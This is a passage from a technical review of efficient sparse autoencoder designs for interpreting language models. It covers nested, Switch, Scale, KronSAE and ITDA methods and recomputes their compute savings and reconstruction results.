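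A nested run saves much more compute if each separate SAE would need its own pass through the language model. Producing activations from the middle of Gemma 2 2B takes about 2.6 billion FLOPs per token. By the 12Md count, training five separate SAEs with Bussmann and colleagues' widths takes another 2.0 billion. Training the nested one takes 1.0 billion, or about 1.5 billion if we count its 50% longer training as extra arithmetic. With the longer training included, the nested run's total is 4.1 billion. That is 10% less than the 4.6 billion for separate SAEs that share activations, and 72% less than the 15 billion needed if Gemma has to run again for each SAE.

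A nested SAE may remove the need to train several SAEs, which is the stronger argument for using one. People train narrow SAEs partly because wide ones lose general features. A wide SAE that keeps those features makes narrow ones less necessary, even if its prefixes reconstruct activations less well than SAEs trained separately at the same sizes.

### One autoencoder for every k

Balagansky and colleagues nest by sparsity instead of width. For each token, their HierarchicalTopK SAE ranks the active latents by strength and requires the strongest j to give a good reconstruction for every j up to a maximum K:

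loss = (1/K) Σ_{j=1}^{K} ‖x − x̂_j‖²

Here x̂_j is the reconstruction from the j strongest latents. The idea extends the second loss term that Gao and colleagues added at 4k, which let a TopK SAE work at more than one value of k.

The main test used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, 1 billion tokens and a width of 65,536. It compared one SAE with K = 128 to separate TopK and BatchTopK SAEs at k = 32, 64 and 128, and to JumpReLU SAEs trained with several penalties. The single SAE matched or beat all of them on explained variance at every L0 up to 128. Above 128, BatchTopK kept improving up to an L0 of about 512.

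The ordinary SAEs adapt badly when a researcher lowers k after training. If an SAE trained at k = 128 runs at k = 32, many of its latents almost never rank high enough to fire. The hierarchical SAE keeps many more of its latents in use. They were also about as easy to explain with 128 active as with 32, whereas TopK and BatchTopK SAEs became less interpretable as k rose.

In the team's 64-token benchmark, a training step with the loss took 1.3% longer than a TopK step with the same fused kernel (10.05 against 9.92 milliseconds). The overhead should stay small with normal batches, because computing 128 errors takes about a million FLOPs per token, or 0.3% of the encoder forward pass.

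Memory would be a bigger problem without a fused kernel. Storing all 128 partial reconstructions for a batch of about 8,000 tokens would take roughly 9 GiB at 32-bit precision, which the kernel avoids. Computing the loss at only every eighth k gave equally good results and cut the extra arithmetic by a factor of eight. Computing it at only every 64th k made reconstruction clearly worse below k = 128.

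Nesting by sparsity can save more training compute than nesting by width, because SAEs of the same width take about the same compute to train at any k. Replacing three runs with one saves about two-thirds of the SAE training compute, and replacing five with one saves about four-fifths. However, the evidence comes from a single language model, and all the quality measures are automated.

The two kinds of nesting probably have opposite effects on absorption. In the "short" example, a dictionary with separate latents has an error of 1 when it can use only its strongest latent, while the absorbing dictionary has an error of 0. The loss at j = 1 therefore rewards absorption. Balagansky and colleagues tested reconstruction, rarely used latents and automated explanations, which wouldn't reveal this effect on absorption.

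### The Matryoshka autoencoder for CLIP

CLIP is an OpenAI model that turns images and captions into vectors in a shared space. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, call their design a Matryoshka SAE, but it also nests by k. It applies TopK with k = 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to the width of the SAE, and adds the weighted errors:

loss = Σ_i α_i ‖x − x̂_i‖²

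The weights are either equal or larger for small k. Giving small k more weight makes the SAE sparser. After training, the researchers usually drop TopK and let every latent with a positive pre-activation fire. The table shows results on ImageNet photographs for SAEs with 6,144 latents.

| | Share of latents at zero | Variance unexplained | Latents dead in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 64 | 95.0% | 17.2% | 335 |
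| TopK, k = 256 | 90.0% | 1.1% | 296 |
| Nested, more weight on small k | 82.9% | 0.7% | 4 |
| Nested, equal weights | 74.8% | 0.2% | 22 |

The nested SAEs have lower error and far fewer dead latents, but they are barely sparse. Even the sparser one activates about 1,050 latents per image to reconstruct a vector of only 768 numbers. The shares of zero latents given for TopK are also puzzling, because 256 active latents out of 6,144 should leave at least 95.8% at zero. A smaller experiment with only k = 128 and k = 256 in the loss is better evidence for nesting. That SAE was about as sparse as the TopK one at k = 128 and reconstructed about as well as the one at k = 256.

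Zaigrajew and colleagues' code runs the decoder again at every level. They list this overhead as a limitation and suggest custom kernels that process the levels in parallel. With 12 levels and dense multiplications, a step would take about 6.5 times as much arithmetic as an ordinary one. A running total would avoid most of the extra arithmetic here too, because each level's selected latents include those from the level before.

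### Nested training in Gemma Scope 2

Gemma Scope 2 is the largest of these projects to use a nested loss. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs and transcoders on every layer of the base and chat versions of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They used "a version of Matryoshka loss" to reduce absorption, according to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*.

The team still trained separate SAEs for different widths and L0 values. Most layers have two widths, about 16,000 and 262,000 latents, and two L0 targets. Four layers of each model have a larger selection, including four widths up to about a million latents and three L0 targets for the residual stream. McDougall and colleagues also list as an open problem whether Matryoshka SAEs resolve feature splitting, so they appear to use the nested loss to get better features and not as a substitute for training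 several SAEs.

The team used the ordering of the latents to save time on SAEs that read and reconstruct several layers at once, such as cross-layer transcoders and crosscoders. They started these models from prefixes of the single-layer SAEs' latents instead of from random values. Simply joining the prefixes produced many near-duplicates, because neighbouring layers contain similar features. The team therefore went through the layers in order and, for each latent they chose, ruled out the most similar one in each later layer. This reduced training time, though they don't give a figure.

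Nesting could in principle have saved much of the training at the four layers that have a larger selection of SAEs. If the residual-stream SAEs cover every combination of four widths and three L0 targets, there are 12 per layer. At equal token budgets, replacing the three narrower widths with prefixes of the widest SAE would save at most about 25% of the arithmetic. The second and third L0 targets account for 67%, so training one SAE for all three targets would save far more, if Balagansky and colleagues' result also holds for JumpReLU SAEs and for a million latents.

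## Switch autoencoders: sending each input to one small expert

Sparse kernels remove most of the decoder's arithmetic, but the encoder still compares every token with all M latents. Mudide and colleagues designed the Switch SAE to skip most of those comparisons. It divides the dictionary into N smaller SAEs, called experts, and a router picks one expert to run for each token.

The idea comes from a language model design called a mixture of experts. A small routing network selects a few sub-networks, called experts, for each token, rather than using all the parameters every time. The total number of parameters can therefore grow without much more arithmetic per token. Google researchers used this design in 2017 to build a language model with 137 billion parameters. A later simplification, the Switch layer, sends each token to a single expert, which reduces communication between chips and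 makes training more stable. Transformers with Switch layers have had more than a trillion parameters. The Switch SAE combines this layer with a TopK autoencoder.

### Choosing an expert

The router is a matrix with one row per expert. It turns the activation x into N probabilities:

p = softmax(W_router (x − b_router))

The softmax function makes the N scores positive and scales them to add up to 1. The token goes to the expert with the highest probability. Each expert is a TopK SAE with M/N latents and no offsets of its own:

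E_i(x) = W_dec,i TopK(W_enc,i x)

If the router picks expert i, the reconstruction is

x̂ = p_i E_i(x − b_pre) + b_pre

Multiplying the expert's output by p_i makes it possible to train the router. Picking the highest probability is an all-or-nothing step with no useful gradient, but p_i changes smoothly with the router's weights, so training can use the gradient of the reconstruction error to adjust them. The expert's output has to be larger to compensate for this factor. If p_i is 0.5, the output has to be twice as long as the vector it is reconstructing.

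Training otherwise closely follows the TopK recipe, including its initialisation. The researchers left out AuxK but warn that dead latents may become a problem on larger language models.

### Balancing the load

A router can fall into sending most tokens to a few experts, because the experts that receive more tokens train faster and then look like better choices. To counter this, the loss includes a second term, multiplied by a coefficient that the researcher has to tune:

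balance loss = N Σ_i f_i P_i

Here f_i is the share of the batch's tokens that go to expert i, and P_i is the average probability that the router gives to that expert. If there are two experts and the router sends every token to the first, giving it probability 0.9 each time, the balance loss is 2 × (1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1) = 1.8. If the tokens and probabilities are split evenly, the loss is 1. The shares f_i have no gradient, but the probabilities P_i do, so training lowers the probability of overloaded experts.

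When the experts run on different chips, balancing the tokens among them increases speed, because the other chips have to wait for the one with the most tokens. Mudide and colleagues found that the extra term also improved reconstruction.

### Results on GPT-2 small

The main experiments used layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The researchers trained each SAE for 100,000 steps with batches of 8,192 tokens, about 820 million tokens in total. They compared Switch autoencoders with other designs, first at equal arithmetic per token and then at equal width.

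In the FLOP-matched comparison, each expert was as wide as the whole TopK baseline, with 24,576 latents. Switch SAEs with 2, 4 and 8 experts therefore had 49,152 to 196,608 latents in total. They had lower error and higher loss recovered than the TopK, Gated and ReLU baselines, and improved further with more experts. Mudide and colleagues found that a Switch SAE often needed only about a tenth of the compute to reach the same error as a TopK SAE.

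At equal width, Switch was consistently worse than TopK on both error and loss recovered. The gap was larger on attention and MLP outputs than on the residual stream. This comparison fixed the total at 24,576 latents, so each expert had 1,536 latents with 16 experts and only 192 with 128. The 16-expert version still beat a Gated SAE on both measures, and the 64-expert version beat a ReLU SAE on both. With 128 experts, Switch beat ReLU on loss recovered, and on error at all but one value of k.

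The forum version, from summer 2024, reports that a Switch SAE can match the quality of a ReLU SAE with up to 128 times fewer FLOPs. The ReLU SAE is a weak baseline, because a much narrower TopK SAE could also match its quality and save a lot of compute.

The forum version also reports that Switch SAEs need a fifth as many steps as the TopK SAE to reach the same error. In the FLOP-matched runs, Switch SAEs with 2, 4 or 8 experts matched the TopK SAE's final error in under 20,000 steps. Mudide and colleagues describe this as training five times faster, but they counted steps rather than hours.

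Fewer steps would be especially valuable because the language model would also have to process fewer tokens. Under 20,000 steps is less than 164 million tokens, so the compute for producing activations also falls by a factor of five. But some of this advantage must come from having more latents. A TopK SAE with 196,608 latents would probably also get below the narrow SAE's final error early in training, at about eight times the encoder arithmetic per token. Whether it is fair to compare SAEs of such different widths depends on how they will be used.

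### Recounting the arithmetic

The factor of 128 is just the number of experts. Mudide and colleagues give a fuller formula that includes the router. A TopK SAE uses about 2Md parameters on each token, while a Switch SAE uses

dN + 2Md/N

The first term is the router and the second is the chosen expert. At six FLOPs per parameter for a training step, the saving is a factor of

2M / (N + 2M/N)

With M = 24,576 and N = 128, the saving is a factor of 96. Adding experts makes each one smaller but the router larger, so the saving peaks at only a factor of 111, when N = √(2M), or about 222 experts.

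This formula still assumes that the TopK baseline does dense arithmetic. With sparse kernels, the baseline's training step takes about 38 million FLOPs per token, not 226 million. The Switch SAE can use the same kernels inside the chosen expert. With a batch of B tokens, its step then takes

2Md/N + 4dN + 8kd + 2Md/B

The FLOPs per token come from the expert's encoder, the router and its gradient, the sparse computations and the pre-bias gradient. The table shows the resulting savings at k = 32 and B = 8,192.

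| Experts | Latents per expert | Saving, both dense | Saving, both with sparse kernels | Saving, dense Switch against sparse TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,536 | 15.9 | 14.5 | 2.7 |
| 32 | 768 | 31.3 | 25.7 | 5.3 |
| 64 | 384 | 59.1 | 38.4 | 9.9 |
| 128 | 192 | 96.0 | 42.7 | 16.1 |

With sparse kernels on both sides, 128 experts cut the arithmetic by a factor of 43. Going from 64 to 128 experts helps very little, because at 128 the expert's encoder takes only a third of the arithmetic and the router takes 44%.

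The last column may be closer to what an efficient implementation would do. Draye and colleagues' sparse decoder was faster than a dense one only when fewer than about 0.15% of the latents were active. With 32 of an expert's 192 latents active, or 17%, dense multiplication would almost certainly be faster inside the expert. By the same threshold, though, a sparse decoder saves hardly any time for a TopK SAE with 24,576 latents at k = 32, where about 0.13% are active. Switch could therefore compare better when measured in hours than it does in the last column.

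The tenfold saving in compute at equal error also depends on which SAEs use sparse kernels. For a TopK SAE with 24,576 latents and a Switch SAE that uses a tenth of its compute by the dense formula, the saving is still a little over ninefold if both use sparse kernels. It falls to 1.7-fold if only the TopK SAE does.

For a single SAE, the pass through the language model limits the saving much more. With that pass included, a sparse TopK SAE takes 168 million FLOPs per token and a sparse Switch SAE of 128 experts takes 131 million, a saving of 22%. If 20 SAEs share the activations from one pass, Switch cuts the total per SAE by a factor of six.

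Each expert has its own dense encoder, so experts could be made to use even less compute. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) combines Switch with a factorised encoder that needs fewer multiplications.

### Counted and executed FLOPs

All these figures describe what a Switch SAE would compute if only the chosen expert ran. A reader of the forum post noticed that the released code seemed to run the encoder for all the experts and then mask the results of the ones the router had not picked. The reader called the claim about FLOP scaling misleading, since training had used far more arithmetic than the graphs showed.

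The objection doesn't affect the quality results. Masking an expert's output gives the same reconstruction as never running the expert, so the measured errors should be the same in an implementation that skips the masked experts, as the reader also pointed out. But nobody had shown that such an implementation would be faster.

The masked code also means that taking a fifth as many steps doesn't always reduce the total encoder arithmetic. With eight experts, the masked code does eight times as much encoder arithmetic per step as the FLOP-matched baseline, so a fifth of the steps takes 1.6 times as much in total. With two experts, it takes 0.4 times as much.

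The same reader asked whether Switch SAEs had trained faster in practice, and suspected that memory bandwidth might limit training more than arithmetic does. Mudide answered that wider TopK SAEs took substantially longer to train on a single GPU, which suggested that the encoder forward pass was a major bottleneck. Mudide added that Switch SAEs save memory because they don't need to store all M latents. Mudide was also working on expert parallelism, which places different experts on different chips.

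This is a reasonable argument that a Switch SAE could be faster, but it isn't a measurement of its speed. The memory saving also depends on whether the code runs only the chosen expert. If it does, a batch of 8,192 tokens with 128 experts has about 1.6 million pre-activations instead of 201 million. Code that computes every expert's pre-activations before masking them doesn't save this memory.

Another participant in the thread wrote a version that loops over the experts and found it much more efficient than ordinary matrix multiplication for large batches and many latents, but the comment includes no measurements.

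### Timing a conditional autoencoder

No one seems to have published timings for a Switch SAE that runs only the chosen expert. The closest test is in *The Router Already Knows* (Bistras and Johnson, 2026), which describes an autoencoder with real conditional execution but no learned router. They studied Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts language model whose own router sends each token to 8 of 128 experts in the layer they chose.

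Their autoencoder gives each of the model's experts its own dictionary of 512 latents, which reconstructs that expert's output. When the model runs expert 76, the autoencoder uses dictionary 76 and keeps its four strongest latents. The model runs eight experts per token, so each token has 4,096 candidate latents out of 65,536, and up to 32 of them fire. The main baseline has the same number of parameters but only eight dictionaries, of 8,192 latents each. It assigns them by the expert's rank in the router's ordering, so every token uses all eight dictionaries and has all 65,536 latents as candidates.

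After 10 million training tokens, the version with one dictionary per expert explained 51.8% of the variance, compared with 48.1% for the baseline. Its encoder scored a sixteenth as many candidates, but it used 10% to 12% more chip time. A second version, which predicts each expert's output from the layer's input, used 10% to 16% more chip time.

Bistras and Johnson didn't complete a profile, so the cause is uncertain. They suspect sending tokens to the right dictionaries, running many small matrix multiplications, and the optimiser, which updates all of the autoencoder's roughly 369 million weights regardless of which dictionaries were used. With 16,384 tokens in a batch, each dictionary receives about 1,024 inputs on average, and chips run a few large multiplications more efficiently than many small ones.

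A Switch SAE could have the same problem. In the 128-expert runs on GPT-2 small, an evenly balanced batch gives each expert 64 tokens. Larger batches or fewer, wider experts would help. Bistras and Johnson describe a fused implementation as a separate project. Their result shows that ordinary code can lose the entire speedup from a sixteenfold reduction in encoder candidates, but it is little evidence of how fast a carefully optimised Switch SAE would be.

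*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) describes a hierarchical SAE that routes inputs without a separate router. The top level is an ordinary TopK SAE, and each of its latents has a small autoencoder attached, which runs only when that parent latent fires and adds a single, more specific latent to the reconstruction. For example, a parent latent for marriage had sublatents for divorce and engagement.

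The small autoencoders need little arithmetic because each works in only four or eight dimensions. On Gemma 2 2B, giving 16 sublatents to each of 16,384 parents adds 262,144 latents. By Muchane and colleagues' formula, this adds under 2% to the multiplications in the forward pass. The method doesn't reduce computation at the top level, because the encoder still has to score every parent.

Muchane and colleagues report that a hierarchical SAE with 64 sublatents per parent matched the reconstruction of a standard SAE at a quarter of the compute. However, it had an advantage in sparsity, because its TopK part activates 32 parents but up to 32 sublatents can fire as well, for a total of 64 latents per token. It also trained slightly faster than a TopK SAE with an auxiliary loss against dead latents. The researchers attribute this to their naive, memory-intensive implementation of that loss, and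 they didn't analyze compute in detail.

### Duplicated latents

Sending each token to one expert reduces quality, because a Switch SAE can use only the latents in the chosen expert, while a TopK SAE can combine any of its latents. One commenter on the forum post gave the example of a token inside brackets in a text about a coup. If one expert has the latent for brackets and another has the latent for coups, the reconstruction can include only one of them. Training can get around this by giving several experts their own copy of a common latent, but the copies use up width.

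Two other commenters expected such copies, and one suggested keeping one expert always on to hold the common features. Mudide agreed that routing to a single expert would force some redundancy. In the later paper, Mudide and colleagues found that 5% to 10% of latents were near-duplicates.

That share is too small to explain much of the gap between Switch and TopK at equal width. If error depends on width as it did for the TopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, losing 10% of the latents would raise the error by only about 1%. This estimate is rough for GPT-2 small, but it suggests that most of the gap has another cause. Experts may contain related latents that aren't similar enough to count as duplicates, or reconstructing a token may require a combination of latents that no single expert has.

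In one control, Bistras and Johnson kept the 128 dictionaries but shuffled the assignment of experts to dictionaries for every sequence. Explained variance fell from 51.8% to 38.7%, below the 45.8% of an autoencoder with only eight dictionaries of 512 latents. Dividing a dictionary into parts can therefore be worse than having a sixteenth as many latents if similar inputs don't reliably reach the same part.

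Ordinary SAEs have redundant latents too. Muchane and colleagues mention separate latents for a French full stop and an English one, even though the language model shares features across languages. They compared the eight strongest latents on the last token of English sentences with those on the French translations. On average, 9.8 out of a possible 16 latents appeared in only one of the two sets for a standard SAE, compared with 8.4 for the hierarchical SAE.

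### Scale SAE: several experts at once

*Beyond Redundancy* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents Scale SAE, which loosens the restriction by letting several experts work on the same token. Its router picks the e experts with the highest probabilities, where e is at least 2. The SAE then pools the pre-activations of all the chosen experts and keeps the k largest overall, so one expert can contribute most of the latents while another contributes none. The reconstruction is the sum of the experts' outputs, each weighted by its router probability.

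The second change, feature scaling, acts on each expert's encoder. It takes the average of the expert's encoder directions, W̄, and stretches every direction's deviation from that average:

Ŵ = W̄ + (1 + ω)(W − W̄)

The factor ω is learned, and in training it always settled on a positive value. A positive ω pushes an expert's latents apart, which Xu and colleagues describe as amplifying high frequencies, by analogy with image processing. An ordinary encoder could learn the stretched matrix directly, so the extra step doesn't let the encoder represent anything new, and any benefit must come from making training easier. After training, a researcher can replace W with Ŵ and drop the step.

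The experiments again used layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Scale SAE split 24,576 latents into 64, 128 or 256 experts and activated 2, 4 or 8 of them respectively, so each token had access to 768 latents. Xu and colleagues report 24% lower reconstruction error than earlier expert autoencoders and 99% less redundancy, counting a latent as redundant if its cosine similarity with another latent is above 0.9. At L0 values of 32, 64 and 128, error was 37% to 43% lower than for the next-best baseline. On loss recovered, measured on biomedical questions, Scale SAE was closer to TopK, which did slightly better at an L0 of 4 or below and worse from 8 upwards.

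Most of the improvement comes from activating a second expert. Activating more than two added little, and 16 active experts did clearly worse at some sparsity levels until feature scaling fixed this. With 16 active experts, scaling lowered the error by 10.9% on average. It also cut the share of redundant latents by more than half at an L0 of 16, one of its strongest results. A 99% reduction must therefore come mainly from using several experts.

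Some duplicates still remain. Xu and colleagues found that the router chose eight experts for the token "apples" in a sentence about fruit. The latents in those experts included ones for plural nouns, plants and fruits, but also two for Apple, the company, both in the same expert.

### Why Switch loses to TopK in these tests

Mudide and colleagues found that the Switch SAE easily beat a plain TopK SAE at equal FLOPs, but in Xu and colleagues' comparison it did not beat it at all. The two teams matched FLOPs at very different sizes. Mudide and colleagues gave the TopK baseline and each expert 24,576 latents apiece, 32 times the length of the activation vector. Xu and colleagues gave them 768 each, equal to the length of the vector.

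Copies of common latents waste a much larger share of the dictionary when experts are that small. If every expert needs its own copy of 500 general latents, an expert with 768 latents has room for only 268 others, so 32 such experts would hold about 9,100 different latents, or 37% of the total. With 24,576 latents per expert, eight experts would hold about 193,000 different latents, or 98% of the total. A dictionary with only as many vectors as the activation has dimensions is also a poor test of SAEs, because researchers usually want many more features than dimensions.

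Small experts may not be the full explanation. Mudide and colleagues trained the same configuration, 32 experts with 768 latents each, and it recovered more loss than a Gated SAE with 24,576 latents. It would be surprising if that Gated SAE were no better than a TopK SAE with 768 latents. Xu and colleagues also report that training was unstable whenever only one expert was active, so their Switch baseline may be weaker than it could have been. If so, the 24% figure overstates the advantage of Scale SAE.

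The FLOP matching also leaves out the router. By the dense formula, a router for 256 experts adds 17% to the arithmetic of a 768-latent SAE, and one for 64 experts adds 4%. With sparse kernels and k = 32, these figures rise to 57% and 14%. Counting the router wouldn't cancel an error reduction of around 40%, but it favours the version with 64 experts and two active, which performed about as well as the others.

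A more useful baseline would be a TopK SAE with all 24,576 latents. Xu and colleagues leave it out of their main comparison because it would use about 32 times as much arithmetic per token as their 768-latent baseline. But running GPT-2 small takes much more compute than training the 768-latent SAE, so with sparse kernels, using the larger SAE would raise total compute by only about 28%. Someone training a single SAE on this model would probably accept that increase.

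Routing can also be used for more than saving compute. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) describes RouteSAE, which uses routing to draw on activations from several layers of the language model. Its normalised error was about 0.18, compared with 0.15 for TopK and 0.35 for a crosscoder.

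## Factorised encoders and dictionaries built without gradient training

A Switch SAE reduces the encoder's computation by skipping most of the dictionary on each token, while KronSAE keeps every latent available but computes them from a smaller set of shared numbers. Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues proposed KronSAE in *Train Sparse Autoencoders Efficiently by Utilizing Features Correlation* (2025). They reasoned that many features tend to occur together, so an encoder doesn't need a separate projection for each one.

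### Two parents for each latent

KronSAE divides the dictionary into h groups, called heads. Each head first computes two short vectors of pre-latents from the activation x:

p = ReLU(P x), q = ReLU(Q x)

P has m rows and Q has n rows. The head then makes one latent from every pair of entries, using a rule called mAND:

z_ij = √(p_i q_j)

If p = (4, 0) and q = (9, 1), the four latents are 6, 2, 0 and 0. A latent fires only if both of its parents do, so the rule resembles a logical AND. Because of the square root, doubling the activation x doubles each latent, whereas a plain product of the parents would quadruple. In runs with 32,768 latents, mAND explained 83.4% of the variance and the plain product 82.7%.

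Together, the heads produce hmn latents from h(m + n) projections. TopK selects among these latents as usual, and each one still has its own dictionary vector in the decoder.

With 16,384 latents and m = n = 4, there are 1,024 heads, and each makes 16 latents from 8 projections. The encoder therefore computes 8,192 inner products, half the usual 16,384. In general, it does 1/m + 1/n of the original work. Kurochkin and colleagues recommend trying m = 2 first because reconstruction is best when m is small, but this always saves less than half the work.

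Halving the encoder's work almost halves the arithmetic in a training step that uses sparse kernels, because the encoder forward pass accounts for nearly all of it. With dense kernels, the same change reduces the arithmetic by at most a quarter. KronSAE still has to compute all the latents before TopK can choose among them, so the selection takes as long as before.

As with Switch, the overall saving depends on how many SAEs share the activations. For SAEs with 16,384 latents trained on Gemma 2 2B with sparse kernels, halving the encoder's compute lowers total compute by 1.4% for a single SAE and by about 18% when 20 SAEs share the activations.

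### Equal arithmetic and equal tokens

The first version of the paper compared KronSAE with TopK at equal SAE compute, so KronSAE trained on more tokens. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, KronSAE explained up to 4.3% more variance at the compute TopK needs for 100 million tokens. At the compute TopK needs for 1 billion tokens, the two explained about the same amount.

This comparison leaves out the language model, which has to process every extra token. For a 32,768-latent SAE on Gemma 2 2B, producing an activation takes about 17 times as much arithmetic as running the whole TopK encoder. The extra tokens would therefore use far more compute than the factorisation saves, unless the activations were already on disk.

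The main comparison in the current version is fairer because every SAE trains on the same 250 million tokens. On Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma 2 2B, KronSAE cut encoder FLOPs by over 40%, and explained variance fell by less than 1%.

A TopK SAE with fewer latents could achieve a similar saving. If explained variance falls by 1% from 0.84, a typical value in these experiments, unexplained variance grows by about 5%. The *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* results suggest that halving the width of a TopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B raises its error by about 6%. So for reconstruction alone, KronSAE may be little better than a narrower TopK SAE that uses the same encoder compute.

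Another of the paper's experiments, with a budget of 1 billion tokens, also suggests that the number of projections matters more than the number of latents:

| Latents | m | n | Projections | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 4 | 8 | 12,288 | 0.822 |
| 32,768 | 2 | 4 | 24,576 | 0.834 |
| 65,536 | 4 | 8 | 24,576 | 0.835 |
| 65,536 | 2 | 4 | 49,152 | 0.844 |

The two middle rows have the same number of projections, but the one with twice as many latents explains only 0.1 percentage points more variance.

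On three small Pythia models, TopK beat every KronSAE configuration at 65,536 latents. At 262,144 latents, a KronSAE with only 36,864 projections came within 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points of TopK. But the TopK SAEs of that size were probably undertrained, because they had trained on just 125 million tokens and did only about as well as those with 65,536 latents.

Kurochkin and colleagues also timed the forward and backward passes. They report that KronSAE scales better than TopK as activation vectors get longer, but they plot the times without stating a speedup. The whole project took about 330 GPU-days.

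### Switch, Matryoshka and JumpReLU versions

The factorisation combines easily with Switch. Kurochkin and colleagues split the heads evenly among eight experts, which also shrinks each expert's encoder. With 32,768 latents and m = n = 4, encoding a token takes 2,048 projections plus the router, about a sixteenth as many as in TopK. For the Matryoshka version, they put whole heads into each nested group, and the factorised encoder further reduced absorption. In a separate test at equal token budgets, the basic KronSAE reconstructed at least as well as TopK, Switch and Matryoshka SAEs for L0 values from 16 to 128.

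JumpReLU is a worse match. The table shows explained variance at three L0 values:

| | L0 = 32 | L0 = 50 | L0 = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.809 | 0.837 | 0.852 |
| KronSAE with TopK | 0.814 | 0.840 | 0.853 |
| JumpReLU | 0.813 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| KronSAE with JumpReLU | 0.790 | 0.817 | 0.828 |

With JumpReLU, the factorised encoder leaves 10% to 13% more of the variance unexplained. These figures are slightly less certain because the researchers estimated them by fitting a curve through runs with other L0 values. The loss is still large enough to discourage the use of KronSAE in a suite like Gemma Scope, which relies on JumpReLU.

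### Latents that can't fire independently

Sharing parents limits which latents can fire together. Take two latents in the same head, z_11 and z_22, that have no parent in common. If both fire, all four of their parents are positive, so z_12 and z_21 are positive too. TopK can remove one of these but not both, because

z_12 z_21 = z_11 z_22

If z_11 and z_22 are both above TopK's cutoff, at least one of z_12 and z_21 must be too. So when a token contains exactly the two features for z_11 and z_22, the SAE must either activate a third latent for a feature that isn't there or drop one of the two that are.

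This does little harm if the features in a head occur together. Kurochkin and colleagues found that latents were more correlated within heads than across them, and that training strengthened this pattern. They also tested SAEs on synthetic data with known groups of correlated features, scoring how well the correlations between dictionary vectors matched the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. KronSAE scored 0.17 to 0.30 and TopK scored 0.12, so both recovered only a small part of the structure.

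The pre-latents are harder to interpret than the latents they produce. One pre-latent in the Qwen2.5-1.5B SAE responded to the suffix "-like", words for geographical directions and spiritual concepts. Pairing it with a pre-latent for regions gave a latent for geographical directions, as a logical AND would. But when it was paired with one for specific names and abbreviations, the result was a latent for steroids and hormones, which no one would expect from either pre-latent's description. Researchers can usually study only the final latents, which scored better than TopK's in automated tests of interpretability.

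Kurochkin and colleagues promised efficient training in their paper's first title, but because of these results they now present the compute saving as a side benefit of a more structured encoder. That emphasis seems right, since KronSAE's reconstruction is so close to that of a narrower TopK SAE.

EleutherAI tried a similar factorisation for transcoders, based on an older technique called product key memory. Two small encoders each produce a set of scores, and every pair of scores, one from each encoder, corresponds to one vector in a much larger decoder. Two encoders with 256 outputs each could address 65,536 vectors. The latents were slightly easier to interpret than TopK's, but beyond a certain size the ordinary transcoders performed better.

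### Building a dictionary from stored activations

Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, remove gradient training altogether. Their dictionary vectors are activations that the language model produced on particular tokens, scaled to unit length. An algorithm from the 1990s called matching pursuit takes the place of the encoder:

1. Compute the inner product of the activation with every dictionary vector.
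2. Choose the vector whose inner product is largest in size, and use that inner product as its strength.
3. Subtract this contribution from the activation.
4. Repeat with what is left until the chosen number of steps, L0, is reached.

Suppose the dictionary contains (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (1, 1). The inner products are 1 and 1.4, so matching pursuit picks the second vector with strength 1.4, which leaves a remainder of (0.16, −0.12). The next step adds 0.16 of the first vector and leaves (0, −0.12). Using both original inner products as strengths would have reconstructed the activation as (1.84, 1.12), because the overlap between the two vectors would count twice. An SAE's encoder has to learn to correct for such overlaps, whereas matching pursuit computes the correction separately for each token.

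To build the dictionary, Leask and colleagues start with some common activations and then go through the training data. Whenever matching pursuit reconstructs an activation with a squared error above a threshold τ, they add that activation to the dictionary. They remove duplicates, since a batch can contain several similar activations whose errors all exceed the threshold. A lower τ gives a lower error and a larger dictionary, so the researcher chooses the error and finds out the dictionary's size afterwards.

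### Minutes instead of hours

Building one of these dictionaries on GPT-2 small took 8 minutes on average. Training SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents took two to eight hours on comparable hardware. Leask and colleagues describe their method as 100 times faster, but by these times it is 15 to 60 times faster.

The speedup comes entirely from using fewer tokens. The dictionaries reached their best performance after about 1.2 million tokens, whereas the SAEs trained on hundreds of millions. Each token takes more arithmetic than in an SAE, because matching pursuit multiplies by the whole dictionary at every step. At an L0 of 40, a full-size dictionary requires 40 of these multiplications per token, compared with six in a dense SAE training step and about one with sparse kernels.

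Using so few tokens helps most with large language models, where producing activations takes most of the compute. Leask and colleagues built dictionaries for the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on a consumer GPU, from a million activations collected in advance. At the time, the largest model with public SAEs had 27 billion parameters.

The dictionaries' main weakness is reconstruction quality. On two small Pythia models, they generally recovered more of the loss than ReLU SAEs but less than TopK SAEs. On Gemma 2 2B, they did much worse than the available SAEs. The researchers didn't benchmark the Llama dictionaries because collecting enough activations would have taken too much compute, so the dictionaries' quality on the models that would benefit most is unknown. The researchers don't recommend replacing SAEs for work such as tracing circuits if public SAEs already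 exist for the model.

A larger dictionary could reduce the error and would still be quick to build. But each dictionary vector is a complete activation. If the superposition hypothesis is right, each vector contains all the features present on one token, and adding more vectors doesn't separate those features.

In the Llama 70B dictionary, which has 17,939 vectors, one vector responds to expressions of surprise and came from the token "surprising", so its source works well as a label. Another responds to offers of help with homework, but it came from the token "a" in an advertisement for such help, and the label alone doesn't show whether the token or its context matters. When a sentence from a camera patent was decomposed, the strongest vector came from a text about electronic imaging. The fifth strongest came from a passage about pregnancy, probably because the patent sentence and the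 passage both mention obtaining information.

### The cost of each use

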